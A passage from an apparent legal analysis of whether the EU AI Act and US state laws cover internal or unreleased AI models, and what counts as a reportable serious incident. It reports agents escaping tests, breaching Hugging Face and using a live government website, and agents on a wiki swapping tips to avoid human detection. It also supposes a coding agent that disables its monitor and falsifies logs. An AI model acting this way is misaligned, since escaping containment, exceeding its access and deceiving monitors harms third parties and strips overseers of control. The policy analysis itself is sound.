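The Code also gives the AI Office less information about internal models. Signatories write a general safety framework and, according to the law firm Kennedys, notify the AI Office of it. They also carry out lighter evaluations at set points in a model's life. Providers must submit a more detailed report on a particular model, with its evaluation results, when they place that model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for models used only internally, regulators may see a company's policy and any serious incidents but little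 else.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators should check whether companies are keeping their commitments in the Code. He also wants regulators to clarify what they could require after an escape, such as restrictions on internet access until the company fixes the problem. This approach looks most promising for companies that already have models on the EU market, since the Commission can examine how they manage those models without first deciding whether an escape is a release.

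### Four cases

The table applies both arguments to four situations, assuming the model in each is large enough to count as one with systemic risk if the Act covers it.

| Situation | Scannell's argument | The official's argument | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a released model under test | fails, because the model is already on the market | an escape is not needed | model duties apply |
| an unreleased model under test, still contained | succeeds | no enforcement | exempt, apart from notification and possibly other life-cycle duties |
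| an unreleased model that staff use daily | does not help, because the use is no longer only a test | an escape is not needed | covered if the use is in the EU and the exception for internal processes does not apply |
| an agent built on an unreleased model escapes from a test | succeeds on the wording | succeeds only if an effect on the market can replace a supply | disputed, but the wording favours an exemption |

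In the first situation, the developer might argue that it was testing a different system. OpenAI's agents ran without the safeguards that customers get, so the company had arguably never placed that system on the market, and Article 2(8) exempts tests of unreleased systems as well as models. This argument could protect OpenAI from duties that apply to systems. It is less convincing for Article 55, which applies to the model, because the Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life.

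In the second situation, whether the Act applies may depend on whether the developer later releases the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company during a pre-release test, and Anthropic later released the model. On the stronger version of the life-cycle argument, the Act could cover that test because the model was on its way to the market. The same argument doesn't cover OpenAI's research model, which was not on its way to the market. The emphasis on supply therefore leads to the strange result that a developer could avoid a duty by deciding not to sell its most dangerous model.

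The third situation is common and often overlaps with the second. Pistillo cites OpenAI's statement that GPT-4 was available internally for six months before its release, and Anthropic's statement that staff made substantial use of versions of Opus 4.7 before its release. METR found in early 2026 that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. If staff in the EU use a coding agent built on an unreleased model, the model may count as placed on the market under recital 97. The exemption in Article 2(8) would then not cover later tests, because they would no longer come before market placement. An investigator would therefore need to know when and where staff first used the model, as well as when the company released it.

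In the fourth situation, it is also unclear what the Commission could do. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but these measures have little effect on a model that was never on that market. Pandit points out that a provider can also say that it has shut a model down and is using another, and OpenAI did deactivate its research model after the breach. Brando Benifei, who negotiated the Act for the European Parliament, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs. But when he listed them for Soares, he described the power to restrict or recall models as applying to those already on the EU market.

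Lawmakers deliberately exempted contained research to support innovation and respect freedom of science (recital 25). Whether the exemption continues after an escape is a question of interpretation that the Court of Justice could settle. The treatment of a model that staff use only outside the EU looks more like a gap in the text. Recital 97 connects internal use to the market only when a system is put into service, and guidance could not easily remove the words "in the Union" from the definition of "putting into service".

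### Internal use in the American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely avoid this problem because their duties fall on whoever trained the model. Those duties could apply in all four situations above. An agent's escape would not change the developer's legal status.

Some duties still depend on release, because all three laws define "deploy" as supply to a third party, which excludes use by employees. In California and New York, developers must publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model, so they don't have to publish one for a model they never deploy.

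Kwon and Casper compare what SB 53 and RAISE require of large frontier developers instead. The two laws are nearly identical on this subject:

- The company's published safety framework must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
- The company must review its assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" internally.
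- It must send the state a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments every quarter.

The second of these duties depends on whether a model is used extensively, a term that neither law defines. Ten researchers who try a model for a week are probably not using it extensively, while a whole engineering department that relies on it probably is. Between these extremes, the number of users, the amount of use or the model's access to important systems could all be relevant. A company that tests a model and gradually gives it more real work might pass the threshold at no clear point.

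The quarterly summaries do not have to include the underlying evaluation data, and the states have no independent way to check them. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March its abilities may have changed considerably, even if the company considered each change too small to disclose.

Illinois is harder to compare because less has been written about it. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that SB 315 lists development among the activities that bring a company under the law, but requires the main public disclosures only when a company deploys a new or substantially changed model. It describes Illinois's annual third-party audits as an indirect check on what happens inside a company. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws, including Illinois's, for limiting the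 sharing of what companies report about internal use. Such reports may contain the first evidence of a national security risk, but the federal government, which would have to respond, might not see them.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, shows how a definition of deployment can weaken a broad duty. The bill would require developers of advanced AI to give the government code, training data and model weights on request. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, but "deploy" means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. According to Kwon and Casper, a company that kept its model internal could break the law for years without facing that sanction.

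### Finding models that never reach the market

A more basic problem for both kinds of law is that regulators may not know an internal model exists. Customers, journalists and outside researchers notice when a company releases a product, but they usually cannot see what its staff use. Kwon and Casper describe the resulting difficulty as circular. A regulator may need to know how much compute went into a model and who uses it to show that a law covers it, but may have no power to demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

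Recent proposals are meant to give regulators this information earlier. Arnold and Llerena want American laws to depend less on whether a model has been deployed and to require regular reports on the most capable non-public models. They argue that these reports would also reduce the pressure to rush assessments before a release. But they warn that if a company has to report only the risk assessments it chooses to carry out, it has an incentive to do fewer, so the law must also set minimum requirements. The commentary in Huxiu predicts that laws will come to include a category of "quasi-provider" for companies that are still training and testing a model, with duties such as stronger network isolation and incident reporting.

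New York's RAISE Act requires large frontier developers to register with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there, and to renew the registration every two years. California has no such register. From the register, New York will know which companies to question, but not which models they use internally or what those models can do.

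## What counts as a serious incident in the EU AI Act

Even when the AI Act covers a model or system, its provider has to report only a "serious incident". Under Article 3(49), an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it causes at least one of four results, whether directly or indirectly:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure"
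- (c) infringement of an obligation in EU law whose purpose is to protect fundamental rights
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that companies trying to build reporting procedures have widely criticised this.

### The Commission's draft guidance

The fullest official explanation of "serious incident" is still a draft, which the Commission issued on 26 September 2025 and opened for comment until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but none appears to exist as of early December. The July amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which made the guidance less urgent and may explain the delay.

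The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* concerns high-risk systems and expressly excludes Article 55, the reporting duty for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. It notes that Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only in relation to AI systems, and it refers model providers to the Code of Practice and the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. The Commission has also published a separate reporting template for model providers, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

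Both duties use the same defined term, though, so a court would probably start from the same meaning for both. The draft is therefore useful evidence of how the Commission might classify a breach like the one at Hugging Face, but it doesn't bind the Commission or a court.

### Incident or malfunctioning

The Act defines neither "incident" nor "malfunctioning". The Commission's draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in how something performs, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or to meet the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. Its examples include misclassifications, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour". The Act's phrase "incident or malfunctioning" suggests that the two are separate, whereas the EU's Medical Device Regulation treats a malfunction as one kind of incident. The Commission advises against drawing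 a strict line between them.

On this reading, almost any agent that does something its developer did not want meets the first condition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an example. Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a mock-up of a US government form. The mock-up would not load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's live website. It submitted 20 unfinished visa applications in May and August, and officials processed none of them. This unexpected behaviour would count as an incident, but nobody suffered a listed harm. The Act does not require anyone to report an incident that isn't serious.

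The condition is harder to apply when a system works as designed and a person uses it to do harm. Suppose a criminal gets a chatbot to write malware. If the provider trained the chatbot to refuse such requests, then the chatbot malfunctioned when it complied. If the provider never tried to prevent this, it is less clear that the chatbot malfunctioned, and a careless provider could argue that there was no incident. A regulator could answer that the malware attack was itself the incident, but the definition requires an incident "of an AI system".

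### Direct and indirect causes

The Commission uses a "but for" test. An incident causes a harm if the harm would not have happened in the same form without it, or probably would not have. This is true even if a human decision comes between the incident and the harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a system indirectly harms a patient by misreading a medical scan, because a doctor relies on the result and chooses the wrong treatment.

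The word "probably" applies only to the cause, so the harm must have occurred. The condition is met if a patient has died and the system probably contributed, but not if the system almost killed a patient.

The Commission would also treat a system as causing harm only when people use it for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, so harm from a user's unexpected mistake would not count. Article 3(49) contains no such limit, though the limit makes sense for a medical scanner, whose manufacturer can specify what it is for.

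This limit fits agents less well. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, and nobody was "using" them to do so. Read literally, the limit might therefore exclude the breach, and the case for a report would weaken the further an agent departed from its instructions. It makes more sense to apply the limit only to users' errors. An agent's departure from its task would then count as a malfunction under the definition.

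### The four harms

#### Death and injury

The Commission takes its list of serious harms to health from EU guidance on medical devices, and it includes life-threatening illness, a stay in hospital, and temporary impairment of a bodily function. A broken wrist would probably qualify, and so would a serious psychological illness, which the Commission describes as one that impairs significant life activities. A chatbot that contributed to a user's severe depression could therefore cause a serious incident through conversation alone.

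This is the clearest of the four entries and the least relevant to the 2026 agent cases, because no public account describes an injury.

#### Critical infrastructure

Article 3(62) of the AI Act defines critical infrastructure by reference to Article 2(4) of Directive 2022/2557, on the resilience of critical organisations. That provision covers any asset, facility, equipment, network or system, or part of one, that is necessary for an "essential service", meaning a service that is crucial for vital social functions, economic activity, public health and safety, or the environment. A power substation clearly qualifies, but a website that hosts AI models is harder to classify because much depends on whether the economy could manage without it.

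The disruption must be serious and also irreversible. The Commission's signs of seriousness include an imminent threat to life and the destruction of key infrastructure, but also "disruption in social and economic activities", which could describe almost any outage. Irreversibility is much harder to show. The Commission's examples include:

- damage that requires rebuilding physical infrastructure
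- contamination of water, soil or air
- the loss of essential records, such as patient data, that nobody can reliably reconstruct
- the permanent loss of a rail junction or substation that would take years to replace

Suppose an agent shuts down a hospital group's computers for four days. If staff restore everything from backups and no patient is harmed, the disruption is serious but reversible, so it falls outside entry (b). If the agent also destroys the only copy of the patient records, the disruption is irreversible and entry (b) covers it. If a patient dies because the shutdown delayed an operation, entry (a) applies whether or not the computers were restored.

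NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, has a lower threshold. It requires organisations in important sectors to report incidents that have caused or could cause severe operational disruption, whether or not the disruption is reversible. The Commission accepts in the draft that an incident reported under NIS2 for severe disruption may also be a serious incident under the AI Act, but only if an AI system caused the disruption and the disruption is irreversible. Many successful cyberattacks on infrastructure would not meet the second condition, because engineers eventually restore the service.

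#### Fundamental rights

Entry (c) is the only one of the four that doesn't contain the word "serious". It requires an infringement of an obligation in EU law intended to protect fundamental rights. The Commission takes these to be the rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include privacy, the protection of personal data and freedom from discrimination.

Read literally, this is so broad that one unlawful loan refusal could be a serious incident. The Commission argues for a narrow reading, because the reporting duty as a whole concerns serious incidents and authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. It would count only infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit scoring system that excludes people from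 certain neighbourhoods, and a biometric system that often misidentifies people of particular ethnic backgrounds.

This is a reasonable policy, but the "large scale" condition comes from the Commission, not the Act, and the Commission doesn't say how many people make a large scale. In one of its examples of indirect causation, a system wrongly marks a single person as unreliable and a lender then refuses them a loan. The example is about causation, so it may not reflect a considered view on scale, but it's hard to see which of the four harms it involves if not this one.

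#### Property and the environment

For property, the Commission mainly considers whether the damage prevents the owner from using it for its intended purpose. The cost is not decisive, but "should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price". Other factors include how permanent the damage is and how it affects people's livelihoods, the surrounding area or related operations.

Measuring damage as a percentage of the property's value produces odd results. An agent that ruins a €300 printer has destroyed 100% of its value and made it useless. If an agent does €900,000 of repairable damage to a €20 million factory, the loss is 4.5%, which is below the minimum. A footnote in the Commission's draft says that seriousness generally depends on scale, scope and monetary value. The Commission could rely on this footnote to avoid requiring a report about the printer, but the footnote doesn't make the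 factory damage reportable.

The test is even harder to apply to digital harm. A company's own records have no purchase price, and neither does free software. The Act also does not define property, so it is unclear whether the term includes data or the money a victim spends investigating a break-in. Agents caused these kinds of loss in 2026.

For environmental damage, the Commission draws on existing EU laws about liability and crime. It would consider the original condition of the environment and the extent, duration and reversibility of the damage.

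### How the OECD's definitions differ

The OECD published its definitions in 2024. It took the four harms partly from the draft AI Act, but it used them to define several categories, while the EU has one.

| | OECD: AI incident | OECD: serious AI incident | AI Act: serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | an event, circumstance or series of events | the same | an incident or malfunctioning |
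| Source | development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems | the same | an AI system |
| Health | any injury or harm | death or serious harm | death or serious harm |
| Critical infrastructure | any disruption | serious and irreversible disruption | serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | violations of human rights; breaches of duties protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | the same, if serious | infringement of duties protecting fundamental rights |
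| Other harm | to property, communities or the environment | the same, if serious | serious harm to property or the environment |

The OECD also defines an "AI hazard", an event in which the development or use of an AI system is potentially harmful. The event is a "serious AI hazard" if it could plausibly lead to a serious incident. The AI Act has no equivalent of either term and no reporting category for incidents that cause minor harm.

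Some smaller differences between the OECD and EU definitions matter for agents. The OECD's phrases "series of events" and "one or more AI systems" make it easy to treat thousands of posts by thousands of agents as one incident, while the EU's wording leaves open whether they would count as one. The OECD definition also includes "development", so it covers harm during training and testing without the need to settle whether a product has malfunctioned. It lists harm to "communities" separately, so harm to a website's users could count even if the website itself suffered no lasting damage.

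The EU's definition is wider than the OECD's on two points. It covers disruption of the management "or" operation of infrastructure, where the OECD's uses "and", and it does not require a rights infringement to be serious. The Commission's draft would largely remove the second difference by interpreting the definition to require a serious infringement.

### Five hard cases

In each of the cases below, a strict reading is limited to the listed harms and the Commission's thresholds. A purposive reading depends on what the reporting duty is for. The first purpose in the Commission's draft is to create an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Others include holding providers accountable and correcting problems promptly.

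EU courts consider both the wording and the purpose of a law. A judge could read "harm" or "property" broadly because authorities need early warning. Adding a fifth harm that lawmakers did not list would be much harder, especially since a provider can be fined for failing to report. All five cases assume that the Act otherwise applies to the provider.

#### The German wiki

Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, checks the 18,000 posts on DSEwiki against the four harms and concludes that they did not reach the threshold. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped working. No published account identifies a breach of a law that protects fundamental rights. Only property harm is arguable, and Hennis thinks unwanted posts on a dormant wiki fall far short of serious harm. Hennis, a consultant, presents this as his own inference from the text,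 not as an official ruling.

The strict reading seems right. Under the Commission's draft, it matters whether the owner can still use the property and restore it, and a site's operator can normally delete posts. The posts may have made the wiki useless for a time, but few people were using it, so the loss was smaller.

A purposive reading starts from the agents' behavior. They ignored a limit on their access, and some exchanged advice on how to avoid detection by people. An early warning system works poorly if it misses this. A regulator who wanted to include the episode could argue that the agents had taken over the site and so deprived its owner of it, but this stretches "serious harm to property" to cover behavior that is worrying for a different reason. Under the OECD's definitions, the episode is plausibly a hazard, and perhaps an incident that harmed a community.

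Even if OpenAI did file a report on the wiki, which the available accounts dispute, the filing would be weak evidence that the event met the threshold for a serious incident. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) assumes that it did and explains why a company might report an event below the threshold. Under a recital in the Code of Practice, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI had also just announced that its disclosure practices needed to expand, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. The Code doesn't settle whether the event qualified either. TNW points out that it sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that the wiki fits neither category cleanly.

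#### Theft of model weights

Suppose intruders copy a frontier model's weights from its developer's servers but have not yet used them. On a strict reading, this is not a serious incident. A stolen file is not a malfunctioning AI system. The developer can also still use the model as before, so the theft does not meet the Commission's main test for damage to property, even if it has wiped out much of the model's commercial value.

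One purposive argument is that the definition covers harm to "property" in general, and a stolen trade secret loses its value. Another is that the Charter protects intellectual property, so a theft might infringe obligations that protect a fundamental right. The same argument is easier to make under the OECD's definitions, which mention intellectual property by name. But both arguments concern harm to the developer, while the main danger is that the thieves might harm other people.

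Neither argument removes the first problem unless an AI system carried out or enabled the theft. The law would then treat two equally dangerous thefts differently depending on who or what committed them. If an AI agent broke into the servers and took the weights, its misbehaviour would be the incident, whereas if a bribed employee walked out with them on a drive, no AI system would have contributed to the theft.

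#### A model that deceives its developer

Suppose a coding agent disables the software that monitors it and writes false entries in its log. Its developer notices a week later and finds no damage. The agent clearly malfunctioned, but the strict reading excludes this case because the malfunction led to none of the four harms.

A purposive reading is not much more likely to cover this event. The event is an excellent early warning, since a developer that cannot trust its monitoring cannot be sure that nothing else has gone wrong. But a court could not interpret any word in Article 3(49) broadly enough to include it. Deception is not a harm to health, infrastructure, rights or property, and the Act does not mention misalignment. California, by contrast, makes certain kinds of deception reportable even if no harm results.

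If the agent's false log hid a fault that later killed someone, the deception would have indirectly caused the death, and the provider would have to report the incident. But the authorities would learn of the deception only after the death.

#### A cyberattack with modest financial loss

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into a small software company's systems and deletes part of its customer database. The company restores the data from a backup in two days and spends €40,000 on consultants. The company is not critical infrastructure, and no personal data leaves its systems.

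On the strict reading, only the property entry could apply. The company has its database back and can use it, so the damage was neither permanent nor disabling. The 5% minimum doesn't help decide the case, because the company built the database itself. The company did lose €40,000, but it spent that money on recovery, which is not obviously "harm to property".

The purposive reading is stronger here than for the wiki, because somebody has suffered a measurable loss similar to those on the list. The Commission's factors include effects on livelihoods and on related operations. If the company had to close, or if its customers could not work for two days, these factors could make the harm serious. A regulator might also want to count the same agent's attacks on 50 small companies together. That would make the total loss €2 million, but the draft has no rule for adding up separate losses. Sidhu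 and colleagues list this among the open problems of incident governance, since nobody has settled whether a failure that recurs or harms many people counts as one incident or many.

#### A data breach as a rights infringement

For entry (c), by contrast, the literal reading is the broader of the two, and the Commission relies on purpose to narrow it.

If an agent takes personal data from a company's servers, this may well have led to an infringement of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which protects a Charter right. The company that ran the agent may have processed the data without a legal basis, or the company that held the data may have failed to secure it. A break-in alone does not prove that the second company infringed an obligation, but someone must have for the incident to count on this ground. If someone did, the exposure of one person's file could be enough, because the definition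 sets no minimum number of people.

Under the Commission's draft, the infringement must also interfere significantly with rights on a large scale. A leak of thousands of medical records would probably qualify, but a leak of a dozen work email addresses would not. Whether a case like Claude Opus 4.7's bulk download of user data qualifies would depend on how many people the data described and how sensitive it was.

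This entry may be the best basis for treating the Hugging Face breach as a serious incident, because the agents obtained some private data. Herbosch and his co-author Hannes Bastians conclude that the breach was reportable under the Act, but they warn that future incidents may not be. The result would be slightly accidental, because most people were alarmed that agents had escaped and taken control of servers, and a similar attack on servers without personal data would be harder to fit into the definition.

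Data protection authorities might hear of such a breach anyway, since the GDPR has its own notification rules. Those rules apply mainly to the organisation that held the data, which may not know that an AI agent was responsible. The Commission promises in the draft to explain later how the AI Act's reporting rules interact with the GDPR's.

### Near misses

In a near miss, unlike a harmless malfunction, harm was a real possibility and something prevented it, often luck or an alert person. In AISI's test, for example, a maintainer rejected the agents' malicious code. The OECD's concept of a hazard is broader than a near miss because it includes dangerous circumstances in which harm hasn't yet come close to happening, such as a monitoring system that doesn't work.

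Article 3(49) requires that an incident "leads to" harm, so near misses fall outside it. The omission looks deliberate, since the drafters evidently had wording for potential harm available. The Act's definition of "widespread infringement" covers acts that have harmed people's collective interests or are "likely to" harm them, and its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable effects. The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation counts an incident as serious if it led to harm, "might have led" to it or might still do so. According to the Commission's draft, even a widespread infringement triggers the AI Act's incident reporting only if it is also a serious incident.

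#### The case for requiring harm

One argument for leaving out near misses is legal certainty. A company should be able to tell in advance when not reporting would break the law. Investigators can usually establish whether someone died or a substation burned down. To identify a near miss, they must judge what would have happened if one fact had been different, and careful people can disagree about that. Sidhu and colleagues treat the boundary between an incident and a near miss as unresolved. If an agent tries a forbidden web address and gets an error message, it might have been about to cause a disaster, or it might have been looking for a software manual.

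The other argument is that a broader duty would produce too many reports. The Commission defends the focus on serious incidents as a filter that keeps out reports authorities don't need to act on. Large developers run very large numbers of agents. Anthropic's first search of its test runs found only three break-ins, but a duty to report every blocked attempt at something forbidden could have produced far more reports. A regulator with a small staff might miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside companies, where automated monitors already produce more alerts than people can easily check.

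#### The case against it

The main objection to a threshold of actual harm is that it gives no warning before the first harm, even though the Commission itself describes the reporting duty as an early warning system. The threshold may work tolerably for a medical scanner, because regulators can learn from a few early injuries and prevent many later ones. It works less well for the risks that justify special rules for frontier models, where the first serious harm could be very large. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs about six weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but Article 3(49) did not make those signs reportable.

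Sidhu and colleagues add that mature high-risk industries formally collect near misses to detect danger, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Voluntary databases partly fill the gap, such as the AI Incident Database, which accepts events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or "near harm". But a public database depends on someone outside the company finding out. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, observes that the public learned of the recent agent incidents only through independent researchers and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators. GovAI takes this as evidence of important gaps in the reporting rules, although the harm threshold is only one possible cause.

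EU law already asks other organisations to judge potential harm, which also weakens the argument from legal certainty. A power company must report a disruption that could have become significant, and a manufacturer of medical devices must report a fault that might have killed someone. AI developers have less experience of how their products fail, so their judgements would be less reliable at first. That is a reason to define near misses carefully, but it doesn't show that a definition is impossible. The argument from volume is stronger, but it supports limiting reports to potentially severe events more than it supports waiting for actual damage. Several proposals would add a category for such events.

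#### Near misses in the Code of Practice

The Code of Practice partly makes up for the omission of near misses. Hennis finds that its safety and security chapter mentions them three times. Signatories use information about near misses to identify systemic risks. If near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, signatories must reassess their safety framework, and in similar circumstances they must update the model's report. The AI Office could therefore learn of a near miss from an updated report, but the Code's commitment on incident reporting covers only serious incidents.

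Companies can also disclose more than the law requires. On 16 September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misalignment faster and revealed further cases in which its models had taken unexpected actions, according to Euractiv. The Commission can ask about such cases whether or not they were reportable. The incidents were already public when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November. Uuk reports that it asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

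## Who must report a serious incident in the EU

The AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report, mainly to national authorities. Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to report to the AI Office. Article 73 is more detailed, but Article 55 currently matters more for frontier AI because the July 2026 amendment left Article 73 with almost nothing to apply to.

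### Article 73 and high-risk systems

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems placed on the EU market to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the member state where it occurred. These authorities are the national bodies that check whether products on sale comply with EU law.

The provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. It also has a final deadline, counted from the day it becomes aware of the incident:

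- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and for a "widespread infringement", which is roughly a breach of EU law that harms, or is likely to harm, people in several member states
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for any other serious incident

A provider has up to ten days to report a death, so some very severe incidents fall outside the two-day limit. But the provider must report the death as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause.

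Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency calls by urgency, which is a high-risk use. On 3 March 2028 it learns that a caller died while waiting for an ambulance, and on 6 March it first suspects that the ranking contributed to the death. It must then report immediately, and in any case by 13 March. If the caller had survived with serious injuries, the final deadline would be 18 March.

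The company might dispute when the reporting period began. An event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to it, so the company could argue that on 3 March it knew only of a death, and that it became aware of a serious incident on 6 March. That would move the final deadline for reporting the death to 16 March. But the duty to report on suspicion would already apply, so the later deadline would matter less.

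The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must also investigate the incident, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must tell the Commission about the incident immediately.

Deployers have a smaller role. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the Article 73 reporting duty itself.

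Even if Article 73 had been in full operation, it would probably not have required a report on any of the 2026 agent incidents. A powerful agent is not automatically high-risk under the Act, whose list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing, but not testing how well an agent can attack software.

### What the July 2026 amendment postponed

When the European Commission published its draft guidance on Article 73 in 2025, it expected the rules to apply from August 2026. Formally, they do, because the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed neither Article 73 nor its starting date.

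The amendment instead postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. These sections set out the main duties of providers and deployers and include Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 binds only the providers of high-risk systems, and probably no system can be legally high-risk until Article 6 applies.

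The amendment also rewrote a transitional rule, Article 111(2). This makes it difficult for a regulator to argue that Article 73 was not postponed because an annex to the Act already lists the high-risk uses and lawmakers would have postponed the article by name if they had wanted to. Under the rule, if a company places a high-risk system on the market before the new dates, the Act applies to the system's operators, including its provider, only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. The rule covers the whole Act except its list of prohibited practices, so every system now on sale falls outside Article 73, however Article 6 is interpreted in the meantime.

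Companies testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions may be an exception and already have to report serious incidents. Article 60 allows these tests under a plan approved by the authority, and requires companies to report serious incidents in accordance with Article 73. The amendment did not postpone Article 60, and these companies cannot rely on the transitional rule because they have not yet placed the system on the market. They could still argue that no system counts as high-risk yet.

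Some systems will remain exempt from reporting well beyond 2027. According to the European Union's recitals, the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model reached the market. If a company sells a recruitment tool in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, it can keep selling new copies in 2029 without having to report serious incidents under Article 73. Companies update AI products often, so many tools will lose the exemption, but the transitional rule doesn't specify how large a change has to be to end it. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

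Article 73 will never apply directly to AI in some products, such as cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. The amendment added machinery to this group. The Commission must add requirements reflecting Article 73 to the machinery rules, and those requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

Lawmakers deliberately postponed the high-risk rules. The recital explaining the decision cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. It does not mention incident reporting, which needs far less preparation than certifying a product, so lawmakers may have suspended Article 73 in practice without intending to.

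### High-risk systems under the AI Office

Article 75(1a), which the July amendment also added, sends some reports on high-risk systems to the AI Office instead of a national authority. It applies if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose AI model inside it. It also applies to AI systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.

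If OpenAI sold a recruitment tool built on its own model, it would report a serious incident to the AI Office. An independent software company that built the tool on OpenAI's model would report to the national authority. Exceptions apply to AI in regulated products and to certain uses, including critical infrastructure. An OpenAI tool for running a power grid would therefore remain under national supervision, even though disruption of critical infrastructure is one of the four harms that make an incident serious.

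Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows how the AI Office's role has changed. The earlier text allowed the office to monitor AI systems whose provider had also developed the underlying model, but it didn't redirect incident reports to it. The new text gives the office sole authority over most of these systems.

The deadlines are the same as under Article 73, but information reaches national authorities differently. Article 73 requires a report to the country where the incident occurred. Under Article 75(1a), the AI Office passes the relevant information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a provider with a representative in Ireland caused an incident in Poland, the AI Office would have to inform the Irish authority. It could also inform the Polish authority, but the provision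 does not require this.

The penalties also differ. Article 99(4) sets EU-wide maximum fines for many breaches of the Act but does not list Article 73, so the fine for failing to report to a national authority depends on national law. For systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence, the amendment extends the Article 99(4) fines to breaches of any applicable provision, "including those not listed". The largest AI companies could therefore face a clearer sanction than the smaller companies that build on their models.

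Like Article 73, Article 75(1a) covers only high-risk systems, so it too will have little effect before December 2027.

### Article 55 and models with systemic risk

The amendment did not postpone the duties on general-purpose AI models. Article 55(1)(c), as quoted in act legal's summary, requires a provider of a model with systemic risk to "keep track of, document and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The provider must report to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, "as appropriate", to national authorities.

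Article 55 sets no deadline in days, and it does not specify when a delay begins or when a report to a national authority is appropriate. Such a report would make the most sense for an incident that a national authority is already responsible for handling.

Few companies have this duty. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety and security chapter assumed that 5 to 15 providers would be subject to it.

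According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules on general-purpose models have applied to new releases since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. OpenAI therefore had reporting duties for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, although the Commission could not yet fine it for breaking them. If a company had still not reported a July incident after enforcement began, the Commission could argue that the breach was continuing and that it could now impose a fine.

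#### A model duty with a system definition

Article 55 concerns models, but the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system. *Recital 115* is the best guide to how the two fit together, and it describes the reporting duty as arising when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". On this reading, the incident can occur in any company's system as long as the model helped to cause it.

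Suppose the company that ranks emergency calls built its software on a laboratory's model with systemic risk, and the caller died because the model misread a transcript. Once Article 73 has effect, this one death will produce two duties:

1. The software company must report to the national authority within 10 days, because it is the provider of the high-risk system.
2. The laboratory must report to the AI Office without undue delay, because its model contributed to the death.

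Article 73 does not require the software company to tell the laboratory about the death, so the laboratory may learn of it from the news or may never find out.

If the software were not high-risk, only the laboratory would have to report the incident, although it would probably know the least about what happened. Nearly all systems are in this position until December 2027.

Recital 115 also mentions the development of a model, which suggests that lawmakers wanted reports on at least some incidents that happen before release. This supports the Commission's position in the dispute over the Act's exemption for testing. But a recital can't override the exemption or make an event without any of the four harms a serious incident.

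### What the Code of Practice adds

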